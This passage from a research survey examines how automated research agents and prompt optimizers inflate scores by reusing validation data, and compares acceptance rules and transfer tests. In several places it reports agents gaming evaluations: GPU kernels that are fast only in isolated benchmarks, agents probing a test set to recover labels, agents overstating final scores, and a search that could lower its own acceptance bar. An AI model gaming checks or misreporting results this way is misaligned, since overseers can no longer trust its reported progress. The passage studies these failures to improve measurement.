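Huang and Xiao then ran pairs of sessions that differed only in whether the validation cases were refreshed partway through. Fresh cases raised the final program's success rate on held-out games by 12.4 points, with an improvement in all nine completed pairs. Three more pairs were started but not completed, which could weaken this evidence. If all three had gone the other way, a result at least this favourable would occur by chance about 7% of the time. Fresh cases give the agent more information about the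 real task, whereas the ladder only limits how much it learns about one fixed sample. However, fresh cases are rarely available in Kaggle-style tasks with a fixed supply of labelled data.

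## Measured inflation on reused evaluation sets, and rules against it

Bertran and colleagues saw little overfitting in searches with at least 5,000 validation items. Hu and Tang studied searches with 16 to 256 items, where the winner's curse should be much larger, and compared the reported scores with accuracy on 600 other items. The same code scored every candidate in a run on the same items, so the inflation cannot come from uneven splits or bugs in the candidates' own scoring code, as it could in the Kaggle results.

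### Models that rewrite their own instructions

The candidates are short instructions that a language model reads before each question. In the main experiments, small Qwen2.5 models answered the questions and rewrote the instructions. The three tasks were TREC (sorting questions by the type of answer they ask for), Banking77 (sorting messages to a bank by what the customer wants) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On TREC, the search started from the instruction "Classify the question."

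Each round has three steps:

1. The model reads the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and writes four new versions.
2. The program scores each version on the validation items, which stay the same for all 20 rounds.
3. If the best version beats the current instruction, it replaces it.

In the main study, the four wrong answers came from a separate pool of questions, so the model received no scores or validation items. Its only feedback was which version had won, which is close to one bit.

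In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate instruction on 600 test questions, and most of the rewrites lowered accuracy. The first rewrite often helped, especially on TREC, where at least 75% of first-round versions beat the one-line starting instruction. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the model and task. Using a larger model to write the instructions did not help much. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote them for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 9% to 20% of its later rewrites were improvements.

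Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses and design before the first run of the main study, and repeated each version of the search eight times. With greedy acceptance, which keeps any change that raises the score, they found:

| Task and model size | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
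| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final validation score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The drop was statistically significant in three of the four rows and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). Withholding the scores from the model did not prevent inflation.

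The inflation was smaller than the simplest formula predicts. With 16 items and 80 equally good candidates whose errors are independent, the best score would be roughly 25 to 30 points too high at these accuracies. Real rewrites share many of their errors, and many are too much worse than the current instruction to get the best score by luck.

On TREC, searches with 16 validation items produced large real gains, but the validation scores overstated them. On Banking77, the validation score rose by 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6. Using 256 items instead of 16 raised the true gain by 10.5 and 6.4 points on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K. On Banking77, no size of validation set produced a real improvement with this model.

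### How well the winner's curse model fits

Hu and Tang first tested their model on the candidates within a single round. They used part of the 600 test questions as a mock validation set, picked the best of the four rewrites on it, and compared its lead over the round's average there with its lead on the remaining questions. With 16 validation questions, only 1% to 51% of the lead remained on the other questions, depending on the setting. The model's predictions of this share had an average error of 0.034 with the measured spread of true effects and 0.064 with an assumed bell curve. The model's inputs came from the same data, so the result supports its description of the noise but isn't a forecast.

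A harder test used estimates from earlier pilot runs to predict the main study's results. It compared each accepted change's apparent gain with its true gain.

| Accepted changes | 16 items: measured / predicted excess | 64 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 9.1 / 9.0 | 3.2 / 3.8 | 0.1 / 1.3 |
| After an earlier acceptance | 5.2 / 9.7 | 1.9 / 3.7 | 0.5 / 1.1 |

The close match in the first row comes from errors that cancel out. With 16 items, the excess on TREC for the smaller model was 1.9 points, compared with a predicted 5.9, and on Banking77 it was 12.9, compared with a predicted 7.0. Each average is based on only four to six accepted changes.

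The gains in the second row are less exaggerated, probably because each new version had to beat a score already inflated by luck. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. It makes greedy acceptance stricter as the run continues, but could also block real improvements. In instrumented runs, only 1.7% of candidates in rounds 11 to 20 beat the current instruction on the validation items, while 16% beat it on the test questions. Most of those test gains were too small to distinguish from zero, so it is unclear how much the search missed.

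Drawing new validation items every round removes lock-in, but it made the result worse in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. The search accepted twice as many changes, and its true gain fell from 21.3 points to 14.4. When most proposals are harmful, each fresh draw gives another bad rewrite a chance to look good. The comparison had only three runs on each side, so it is weak evidence against refreshing the items. Huang and Xiao's game-playing agents did better with fresh cases, perhaps because the agents could also use the new cases to find faults in their programs.

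### Stronger starting points and two prompt optimizers

A one-line instruction is easy to improve, which could make these searches look more effective than they would be in practice. Hu and Tang therefore gave a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, a competent instruction from one of its own earlier runs. Over eight runs with 16 validation items, the reported gain averaged 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the true changes were −1.5 and +0.2. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the true gains were 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added four of the eight runs after seeing results from the first four, so the exact significance levels are uncertain, but both sets of four show the same pattern.

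They also tested two published tools that improve prompts automatically. GEPA uses an LLM to rewrite the instruction based on failures on small batches of training questions, then returns the version with the best validation score. MIPROv2 first generates a fixed set of instructions, then searches among them. For both, Qwen3.5-4B answered the questions and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. Each GEPA run below has a budget of 1,000 scored answers, and each MIPROv2 run has 24 trials.

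| Tool and task | 16 items: reported / true gain | 256 items: reported / true gain |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

With GEPA, a small validation set made the reported score far too optimistic but did not clearly make the final instruction worse. This is probably because the budget was fixed. Scoring an instruction on 16 questions uses less of the budget than scoring it on 256, so the search with the smaller set could try about ten times as many rewrites, which roughly made up for its poorer choices among them. MIPROv2 compared nearly the same proposals at both sizes, and the larger set doubled the true gain on TREC but required 16 times as much evaluation.

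Running GEPA for longer with 16 items mainly improved the reported score. After 2,250 scored answers on TREC, the reported gain was 45.0 points, but the real gain was 18.5. In the searches with large inflation, it was up to 1.9 times what the winner's curse model predicts. The model doesn't account for GEPA repeatedly using validation scores to choose which instructions to keep as parents.

These experiments use short instructions and very small validation sets, so the numbers do not carry over directly to agents that write machine-learning programs. However, the experiments show that a validation score can be inflated even when the scoring code is correct.

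### A search that fitted six models

An agent can have many measurements but very little independent validation data. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) report a clear example of this in *CUA-Speedrun*, which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Testing these computer-use agents is slow, so the researchers wanted a small set of tasks that predicts a model's score on a full benchmark.

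Aggarwal and colleagues gave a coding agent the results of six models on 107 tasks. The agent had to write a method that picks 32 of the tasks and uses them to predict a model's score on all 107. The validation procedure left out one model at a time, fitted the method to the other five and measured the error on the sixth. The agent received the average error and could revise its method. They kept the results of a seventh model hidden throughout.

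| | First method | Last of 34 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Validation error, six models | 2.43 points | 0.01 points |
| Error on the unseen seventh model | 3.90 points | 4.00 points |

The validation error almost vanished, but the error on the new model did not improve. Although there were 107 tasks, the methods had only six known full scores to reproduce. There are about 10²⁷ ways to pick 32 tasks out of 107, so some of them will match those six averages almost exactly. Leaving out a model during scoring gave little protection, because the agent already had that model's results when it wrote the method.

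Testing on one unseen model isn't enough to tell whether the later methods were slightly better or worse in general. But the near-perfect validation score did not predict performance on that model.

Aggarwal and colleagues chose their published method in a similar way, by repeatedly leaving out one model. Their method is simpler than the agent's, which limits how closely it can fit the known results. For the benchmark OSWorld, they adopted a set of 50 tasks whose average error on left-out models was 2.16 points. The error was 4.36 with 49 tasks and 4.21 with 51. They chose 50 because it preserved the ranking of models, not because it had the lowest error, but such jumps suggest that the 2.16 figure is low by chance.

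### Stricter rules for accepting a change

The obvious way to keep fewer lucky changes than greedy acceptance does is to require stronger evidence. Hu and Tang compared several acceptance rules, most of which use only the items on which the new and current versions differ. The new version wins an item if it is right and the current one is wrong, and loses an item in the opposite case.

McNemar's paired significance test calculates how often a new version that is no better than the old one would, by chance, win at least this many of the items where only one of them succeeds. At the 5% level, a version with no losses needs five wins, because five fair coin flips all come up heads about 3% of the time. The 5% limit on false positives holds for one version chosen in advance and tested on new items, but not if that version was first picked as the best of four or the items were reused.

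PACE, a sequential test published by Zayx Shawn in 2026, works like a series of bets. It starts with 1 unit of money and stakes half of what it has on the new version at every item where the two versions differ. A win multiplies its money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. PACE accepts the change once it has 20 units, which takes at least eight wins, since seven straight wins give 17.1 units and eight give 25.6. If the new version is no better, the bets don't make money on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. This guarantee holds no matter when the test stops, but it covers only one fixed candidate on new items.

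**Confirmation on a second half.** The search picks the best of four versions on half of the validation items and accepts it only if it also beats the current version on the other half. This removes the advantage of picking the luckiest of the four, but each comparison uses half as much data. Once the search reuses the second half, it can overfit to that half too.

The **Bayesian threshold** follows from the shrinkage formula, using a pilot run to estimate the average and spread of the proposals' effects. On TREC with the smaller model, later rewrites had an average effect of −9.4 points and a typical spread of 7.1. If a rewrite changes the outcome on a tenth of the items, the simple version of the formula requires a measured gain of 11.7 points on a 16-item set, which is a net lead of two items, compared with one for greedy acceptance.

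Hu and Tang first tested the rules on isolated decisions, with newly drawn validation items each time. Then they ran complete searches that reused the same items for 20 rounds. These are the results with 16 items, as the difference in true accuracy from greedy acceptance:

| Rule | One decision, new items | Whole run, reused items |
|---|---|---|
| Paired test at 5% | +0.5 points | About −5 points |
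| PACE | +0.5 points | Not tested in the main study |
| Confirmation on a second half | +0.5 points | −1.6 points |
| Bayesian threshold | +0.8 points | −2.1 points |

Every rule beat greedy acceptance on isolated decisions, mostly by rejecting more changes, but none of the rules tested in the main study beat it over whole runs. Confirmation and the Bayesian threshold did worse than greedy acceptance over whole runs, though those differences could be due to chance. Averaged over the four settings, the 95% confidence interval for the Bayesian threshold's difference from greedy acceptance is −4.3 to +0.1 points, which makes a useful overall benefit unlikely.

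Part of the explanation is that changes can hardly ever pass a strict test with 16 items. The paired test accepted three changes in 32 complete runs, while greedy acceptance accepted 69. On Banking77, rejecting everything was about as good as any other policy, but on TREC it gave up gains of 7 and 12 points. Lock-in probably matters as well. Greedy acceptance is already cautious because a new instruction has to beat the current one's lucky score, so an extra threshold rejects real improvements along with bad changes. Isolated decisions on new items have no lock-in.

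Smaller exploratory runs included a variant of PACE that adjusts its bets. With 16 items, it accepted nothing. With 64 items on TREC, its true gain was 16.0 points, compared with 17.8 for greedy acceptance, and its final validation score was 0.3 points too high, compared with 7.4. Each method had only three runs, so the difference in gain means little, but the results suggest that a strict rule can make reported scores more accurate while giving up little true gain, if it has enough data to accept anything.

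### REUSE: allowing for every possible history

None of these rules fully accounts for adaptive reuse. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) designed a rule called REUSE to account for it. The search receives only the change that REUSE accepted, if any, so they can count the possible series of decisions, much as Bertran and colleagues did for the one-bit ladder.

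Before round t, if the search has accepted p changes and tests K candidates per round, there are C(t−1, p) × K^p possibilities. REUSE divides the total permitted error α among all of them, so that each comparison may be wrong with probability at most

δ = α / [t(t+1) × (p+1)(p+2) × C(t−1, p) × K^(p+1)].

The extra K corrects for choosing among the current candidates. The factors t(t+1) and (p+1)(p+2) keep the sum of all the error probabilities below α, however long the search runs. REUSE uses part of δ for a paired test like McNemar's and the rest for a lower bound on the improvement. With probability at least 1 − α, every change accepted during the run is a real improvement, and the total improvement is at least the running sum of the lower bounds.

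This guarantee requires a lot of data. With α = 5%, four candidates per round, and half of δ for the test, a candidate with no losses needs ten wins in the first round. In round 10, after one earlier acceptance, it needs 22 wins, which is impossible with 16 items. If there are 2,000 items and the two versions differ on 200 of them, the new version must win about 70 more than it loses, a gain of 3.5 points. With 10,000 items and the same rate of disagreement, the required gain falls to about 1.6 points.

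Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a task closer to the work of research agents. In each round, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest cover. A change could be, for example, a different type of model, other input variables or new settings. Qwen's feedback came from a separate set of 20,000 examples. Sun and colleagues ran 30 searches of 200 rounds for each rule at each validation set size, and used 50,000 further examples to measure the true effect of every accepted change.

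| Rule and number of validation items | True improvement | Accepted changes per run | False acceptances in 30 runs | Excess in reported improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 2,000 | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 |
| Paired test at 5%, 2,000 | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| Bonferroni-style, 2,000 | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 |
| REUSE, 2,000 | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Greedy, 10,000 | 7.19 | 14.2 | 71 | 0.15 |
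| Paired test at 5%, 10,000 | 7.23 | 8.1 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Bonferroni-style, 10,000 | 6.90 | 6.5 | 0 | 0.10 |
| REUSE, 10,000 | 7.19 | 5.9 | 0 | 0.06 |

Improvements are in percentage points. A false acceptance is an accepted change that did not raise accuracy on the 50,000 test examples. Sun and colleagues call their paired test "PACE-style", but it is an ordinary McNemar test on all the items, without PACE's series of bets.

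REUSE accepted about 270 changes, none of them falsely, while nearly a fifth of the changes accepted greedily with 2,000 items were false. But both methods ended with the same true improvement. Neither study found a rule that reliably produced a better final system than greedy acceptance. The studies differ on how much strictness hinders the search. In Hu and Tang's searches, 16 items were too few for a strict test to detect real gains. Sun and colleagues had at least 125 times as many items, so REUSE could accept only large, well-supported changes and still match greedy acceptance.

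The false acceptances were probably mostly harmless. A change with no effect has about an even chance of being counted as false, and greedy acceptance did no worse despite accepting 75 false improvements over 30 runs. Avoiding them is still somewhat useful, because a log of 13 supposed improvements is a poor guide to which ideas work when two or three of them are false.

With 2,000 items, REUSE accepted more than twice as many changes as the Bonferroni-style rule and improved accuracy three times as much. Its error formula alone doesn't explain this lead. The Bonferroni-style rule divides an error of 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons in a run. If REUSE used the same 5% and tested all eight candidates each round, it would require stronger evidence than the Bonferroni-style rule at every step after its first acceptance. Sun and colleagues allow the search to pick a single candidate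 with other data before using the validation items, which removes the penalty for testing eight, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of this step.

The guarantee also covers only chance and adaptation to the sample, not evaluation exploits that work on new data too.

### A moving threshold for trading strategies

Finance has long had this problem, because anyone who tests enough trading rules on past prices will find one that looks profitable. Analysts normally correct for the number of attempts after the search. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, made the correction during the search, so that the threshold changes with every attempt.

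In this system, an LLM proposes a strategy, the software simulates it on past prices, and the results guide the next proposal. The score is the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its standard deviation. The search accepts a strategy only if it beats the best so far and exceeds a threshold that Gençay calls the bar:

B = √V × K(N).

V is the variance of the scores so far, N is the number of attempts, and K(N) is the factor κ from the winner's curse formula. With 100 attempts and a variance of 0.12, the bar is about 0.88. The system checks the winner again at the end and reports "no certifiable discovery" if the winner falls below the bar.

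Gençay ran 53 searches with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, almost all with about 100 attempts each. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy, but only one of the 37 with it did. None of the selected strategies, including the one that passed the bar, had a Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero on later data that the search had not used.

The refusals are therefore consistent with the later data, but they don't show that the bar can identify good strategies, because a bar that rejects almost everything will look accurate when few strategies work. The confidence intervals extend about 0.9 in each direction, so they only rule out large profits. Gençay also didn't test the bar on a strategy known to work, so nobody knows how often it would reject a real discovery.

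Using the bar to decide when to stop did save money. Searches ended once the bar had stayed at or above the best score for three attempts in a row, which took eight or nine attempts and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80. The final strategies were not clearly worse.

A search can also lower the bar without finding anything better. Suppose it has made 30 attempts whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. The bar is then about 1.04, and the best strategy, which scores 0.90, fails. The search then adds 30 strategies whose scores all equal the average. K(N) rises from 2.07 to 2.35 with the extra attempts, but the standard deviation falls to 0.35. The bar drops to 0.82, so the strategy that scored 0.90 now passes.

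Gençay reproduced this with scripted candidates. Adding 30 near-average strategies to 12 recorded searches lowered the bar by a median of 0.18. Two defences limited the effect:

- A minimum value for V, fixed in advance, reduced the fall to 0.05.
- A bar that can rise but never fall removed it completely.

The drawback of the second defence is that a wide-ranging search with highly varied scores can permanently raise the threshold. This creates some incentive to avoid bold ideas once the search has found a good candidate.

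There is little evidence that LLMs exploit the bar on their own. The share of GPT-4.1's strategies that closely resembled earlier ones was 69% when it could see a bar that could fall, 65% when it could not see the bar, and 64% with a bar that never falls. The direction of the difference fits the theory, but each setup had only three runs, and the difference nearly disappears under other definitions of close resemblance.

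These near-copies also make the number of attempts misleading. By one measure, 100 strategies contained only six to eight independent patterns of returns, so a bar based on 100 attempts is stricter than necessary. But using the smaller number inside the search would make cheating easier, because an agent could add copies that reduce both the variance and the apparent number of attempts. Gençay therefore calculated the smaller number only after the search had ended.

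### Reporting the gain accurately

Using the same threshold for every candidate can change whether the search reports a success, but not which candidate ranks first. If the aim is only to report the gain accurately, there is a much simpler method.

Hu and Tang keep a small test set out of the search and use it to score only the starting instruction and the current one. They compared these scores with the results reported by the search in 151 runs with 16 validation items.

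| How the gain was estimated | Extra answers to score | Average error | Typical size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search's own validation scores | 0 | +10.8 points | 15.5 points |
| Validation scores with shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 points | 10.7 points |
| 16 unused items | 32 | 0.0 points | 10.7 points |
| 64 unused items | 128 | 0.0 points | 5.7 points |
| 128 unused items | 256 | −0.1 points | 4.4 points |

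(The last column is the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.)

With 64 unused items, the average bias disappeared, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. The average true gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so it is often impossible to tell from one such check whether a particular search achieved anything. Reducing the error to 2 points would take roughly 500 items.

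Shrinkage requires nothing extra and also removed most of the average bias, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were real, and too little on Banking77 and GSM8K. The formula estimates how much of a candidate's lead over the others in its round is luck. It can't detect luck that a series of related versions has inherited from the same reused items.

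Checking the result on unused items requires scoring far fewer answers than using a larger validation set. A 20-round search with 16 validation items scores 1,280 answers, and checking two versions on 64 new items adds 128. This gives a more accurate estimate than a search with 64 validation items, which scores 5,120 answers and whose estimate is typically off by 9.0 points. But the larger validation set helped the search find better instructions on TREC, which the final check can't do. The check loses its value if the agent sees a disappointing result, resumes the search and uses the same items again.

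Fresh items do not remove the randomness in a model's answers. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an untrained model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, using settings that should always select the most likely next word. The model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine. In a further test, sending requests to the server one at a time cut the changed verdicts from 16 to 4, so most of the changes came from how the server processes several requests at once. When success rates over 128 answers per problem were compared instead, the model appeared to learn none and forget one.

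GSM8K had the same problem in Hu and Tang's study. Accuracy on the 600 test questions with the unchanged starting instruction ranged from 61.0% to 64.3% across runs.

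## Whether the gains hold on new tasks and in real use

Scoring the final candidate on unused items shows whether a gain is real for that kind of data, but users often need the gain to carry over to other settings. A training recipe found on a small model may have to work on a large one, and a program that is fast in a benchmark has to be fast inside a company's product. A transfer test checks this by measuring the agent's result on something the search did not optimise for.

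### Autoresearch: one file and five minutes

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a simple agent that tries to improve the training of a small language model. Fortune (2026) lists its three parts: a single file that the agent may change, a single metric, and a fixed time limit for each experiment. Each training run lasts five minutes, and the agent keeps its change if the validation loss falls and reverts the file otherwise.

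In one overnight run, the validation loss fell 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. Bits per byte is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of the validation text, so lower is better. Some of the drop came from changes that the agent carried over from an earlier run and applied at the start.

At five minutes each, about 100 experiments fit in a night, all scored on the same validation text. On the project's discussion page, one reader asked Karpathy whether so many experiments would eventually spoil the validation set. Luck in training is a more immediate problem. Karpathy's notes mention two settings from earlier work that did not help again, a gradual warm-up of the learning rate and the random seed 137. A seed only changes the random numbers used in training, so any gain from it is luck, but a rule that keeps every improvement will also keep a lucky seed.

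The time limit can also favour changes that work only in short runs. One of the carried-over changes halved the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes. In a run that lasts for days, updates are less scarce and a larger batch may work better. Only a longer run would reveal this problem, because after five minutes the model trained with smaller batches is better and would also score better on new validation text.

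### An agent that rewrites its own program

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more thoroughly. In the inner loop of their system, AIDE², a research agent improves code on a set of tasks. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's program. The new version becomes the starting point for further rewrites only if its solutions get a better average score on data that the inner agent never sees.

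The inner agent can't tune its solutions to the data used for grading, but the outer loop uses those data to choose among agents, so they serve as its validation set. Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade beat the current agent on the scores the inner agent could see. An outer loop that relied on those scores might have accepted them.

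One change in the final agent could have raised the grade without making it a better researcher. A scoring script for one task failed every test case whenever a single case crashed, and the agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues therefore needed benchmarks that had played no part in the search, and they used four:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent after 47 rewrites | Final agent | Agent built by people |
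|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 ± 33 | 1,713 ± 26 | 1,790 ± 9 | 1,511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench Lite (percentile rank) | 67.8 ± 0.6 | 73.0 ± 0.5 | 72.2 ± 1.1 | 70.8 ± 0.7 |
| FML-bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.26 ± 0.21 | 0.80 ± 0.00 | 0.79 ± 0.01 | 0.40 ± 0.19 |

(The ± figures are standard errors.) The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, so the rise in the grade is not fully explained by the outer loop fitting its own tasks. The weather result is the most surprising because none of the selection tasks involved weather or physics, but it covers only one task and three runs per agent. Both rewritten agents found the same kind of improvement in every run, while the other two agents each found something comparable in at most one run.

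The comparison with the human-built agent is less clear. That agent is a product of Weco AI, the company behind the study. The final agent scored well above it on the programming contests, but the two were level on FML-bench and only about one standard error apart on MLE-bench Lite. After the 47th rewrite, only the programming contest scores clearly improved, so the later rewrites transferred less broadly than the earlier ones.

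Part of the gain came from fixing a weakness in the starting agent, a stripped-down version of AIDE. That agent put its whole history into every prompt, and five of its 54 runs on FML-bench ended early because the prompt became too long. The final agent used short summaries, and by the end of a run its prompts were about seven times shorter on MLE-bench Lite and 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench. Each run on these two benchmarks had a $5 budget, so shorter prompts left more money for experiments. This improvement is useful, but it is easier to find than a better way of choosing experiments.

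To correct for lucky scores, the final agent also lowered each candidate's score according to its distance from the median of the leading candidates. Like ordinary shrinkage, this preserved the order of the candidates, so it never changed which one the agent submitted.

Srikanth and colleagues ran the procedure two more times, and those runs accepted only two and four rewrites. The agents tested on the four external benchmarks came from the run that accepted seven, so their results may be better than a typical run would produce. The researchers also tested whether a rewritten agent was better at rewriting agents. After three runs each, the rewritten agent and the human-built agent ended with average grades of 0.780 and 0.782, which is no evidence that improved agents speed up further improvement.

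### Speedups measured alone and inside real training

Srikanth and colleagues also had the agents speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a graphics processor. During the search, the agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own. The researchers then used the kernels to train three neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained.

A case counted as reward hacking if the kernel was over 2% faster when run on its own, but lost more than half of that speedup or crashed when used in training. The starting agent reward hacked in 21 of 38 cases (55%), the agent after 47 rewrites in 15 (39%), and the final agent in 12 (32%). The human-built agent also had 15 such cases.

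"Reward hacking" is a broad label for this, since a kernel can lose its advantage in training whether the agent exploited the speed test or legitimately tuned the kernel for inputs of one size. Either way, the kernel's speed measured in isolation is a poor guide to the speed a user would get. The fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, and the difference between 12 and the human-built agent's 15 could easily be due to chance. An agent could also lower its rate by finding fewer speedups, since a kernel counts only if it is faster in isolation.

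### Agents that choose their own tests

Researchers supplied the score in these experiments, but Huang and Xiao left scoring to their agents, which wrote programs to play games. Each agent started with a description of the game, a way to play it and an empty file, and the finished program had to play without calling an LLM. The agent chose the tests and decided when to stop. Huang and Xiao saved the intermediate versions and later scored more than 5,000 of them on hidden games.

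In the dungeon game, programs written in a single attempt won at most 27% of hidden games on average. Letting the models experiment in the game added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the baseline was a single attempt, this comparison doesn't show how much best-of-N would have gained.

The agents' measurements during development were not consistently too high. Huang and Xiao compared 527 of them with hidden scores and grouped the results by model and setting. The median error was positive in ten groups and negative in ten. However, the scores that agents claimed for their finished programs exceeded the hidden score in 10 of 12 cases in sessions with a time limit and 8 of 9 in sessions without one. The winner's curse would produce this pattern, but agents may also have described their final results too favourably.

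Picking the best saved version in hindsight has the same bias. When Huang and Xiao used the hidden games to pick the best saved version of each dungeon program, it seemed to beat the submitted version by a median of 0.05 on the exam's scale. When they used half of the games to pick the version and the other half to score it, the advantage fell to 0.01. In most sessions, the agent lost little by submitting the version it did.

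Success at one difficulty level poorly predicted success at a harder one. In the strategy game StarCraft II, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs against the "Elite" opponent, and they won 12, 16 and 16 of 16 hidden games at that level. Against the stronger "Insane" opponent, its Elite programs won at most one game in six. A program it developed against the hardest opponent won 59 of 60 games across all ten levels. In Civilization, three of its programs won all 48 hidden games under the conditions they were built for and 74% of the decided games under seven other conditions. Testing on new maps at the same difficulty is a fair way to check for sampling luck, but it gives little evidence of how a program will perform against a different opponent.

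Careful work on one problem did not guarantee a good program either. In one Civilization session, new settlers kept dying. The agent blamed enemy attacks and built escorts, then found in a log that the settlers were starving. It changed the rule for building settlers and confirmed that a new one survived, but the finished program won only 2 of 16 hidden games. In another session, the agent tried about 300 versions over about 190 hours, and its final program won none. Two other sessions with the same model and game produced programs that won 12 and 16.

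Refreshing the validation games gave a gain of 12.4 points with Claude Fable 5, but this benefit also failed to carry over to other models. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear gain, perhaps because its programs already won nearly every game before the refresh. With Claude Sonnet 5, the estimated effect ranged from a loss of 8.5 points to a gain of 2.5, and in some sessions the model never used the games it was offered.

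### Automated alignment research

Anthropic has tested research agents on AI safety problems, including how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label the examples. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured success as the share recovered of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a method that brings the strong model to 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, or 0.75 of the gap.

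The task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

Both results come from what Wen and colleagues call a held-out test set, but the agents could submit predictions for it as often as they liked and see the score each time. The researchers acknowledge that this made it a validation set. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one. Others worked out individual labels by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. The 0.97 score is therefore likely to be too high, though by how much is unknown.

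Wen and colleagues moved two of the methods to other tasks, changing only their settings. The best method also worked for checking mathematics answers and code. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code, because it relied on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse on code. A third test used Anthropic's own training system and a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4. One of the leading methods, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original setting, improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they drew too little information from the larger model, and they tried only one way to do it.

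Even testing on harder problems can fail to expose an exploit. On the mathematics task, agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so they could label answers without using either model's judgment. This exploit also worked on the harder problems set aside to test generalization, because the most common answer was usually right there too.

### A study with separate tests

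A later Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, avoided several of these weaknesses. The researchers had agents reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions.

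The combined score was the geometric mean of the progress on each benchmark, where progress is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 0% on a third therefore scores zero, which makes it harder to succeed by fitting one benchmark. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark, the result did not generalise.

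Another benchmark, which the agents never saw, was the selection set. The final test was Petri, a tool in which one LLM invents conversations to provoke the bad behaviour and judges the replies. The method with the best validation score beat the untrained model on the selection set for all ten behaviours. The selected method also beat the untrained model in almost all Petri tests, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

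We can be more confident that there is an improvement than about how large it is. Chen and colleagues point out that each leading score is the best of about 150, so on average it overstates true performance. Their comparison with 28 human researchers is also uneven because the researchers submitted written ideas and could not revise them after seeing results.

The methods may have weakened the ability to follow precise instructions. Scores on a test of this ability fell for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and such a consistent decline suggests a real loss. None of the drops was large enough to disqualify a method, because the test had only 200 prompts and could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points.

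In a last experiment, closer to production, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 sets of training data in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But here Petri's scores guided the search, so the 65% is a validation score and probably somewhat inflated. Anthropic says the best data was roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal alignment training. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the normal training presumably has to achieve much more than a good score on one audit.

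### Inventing a method instead of improving one

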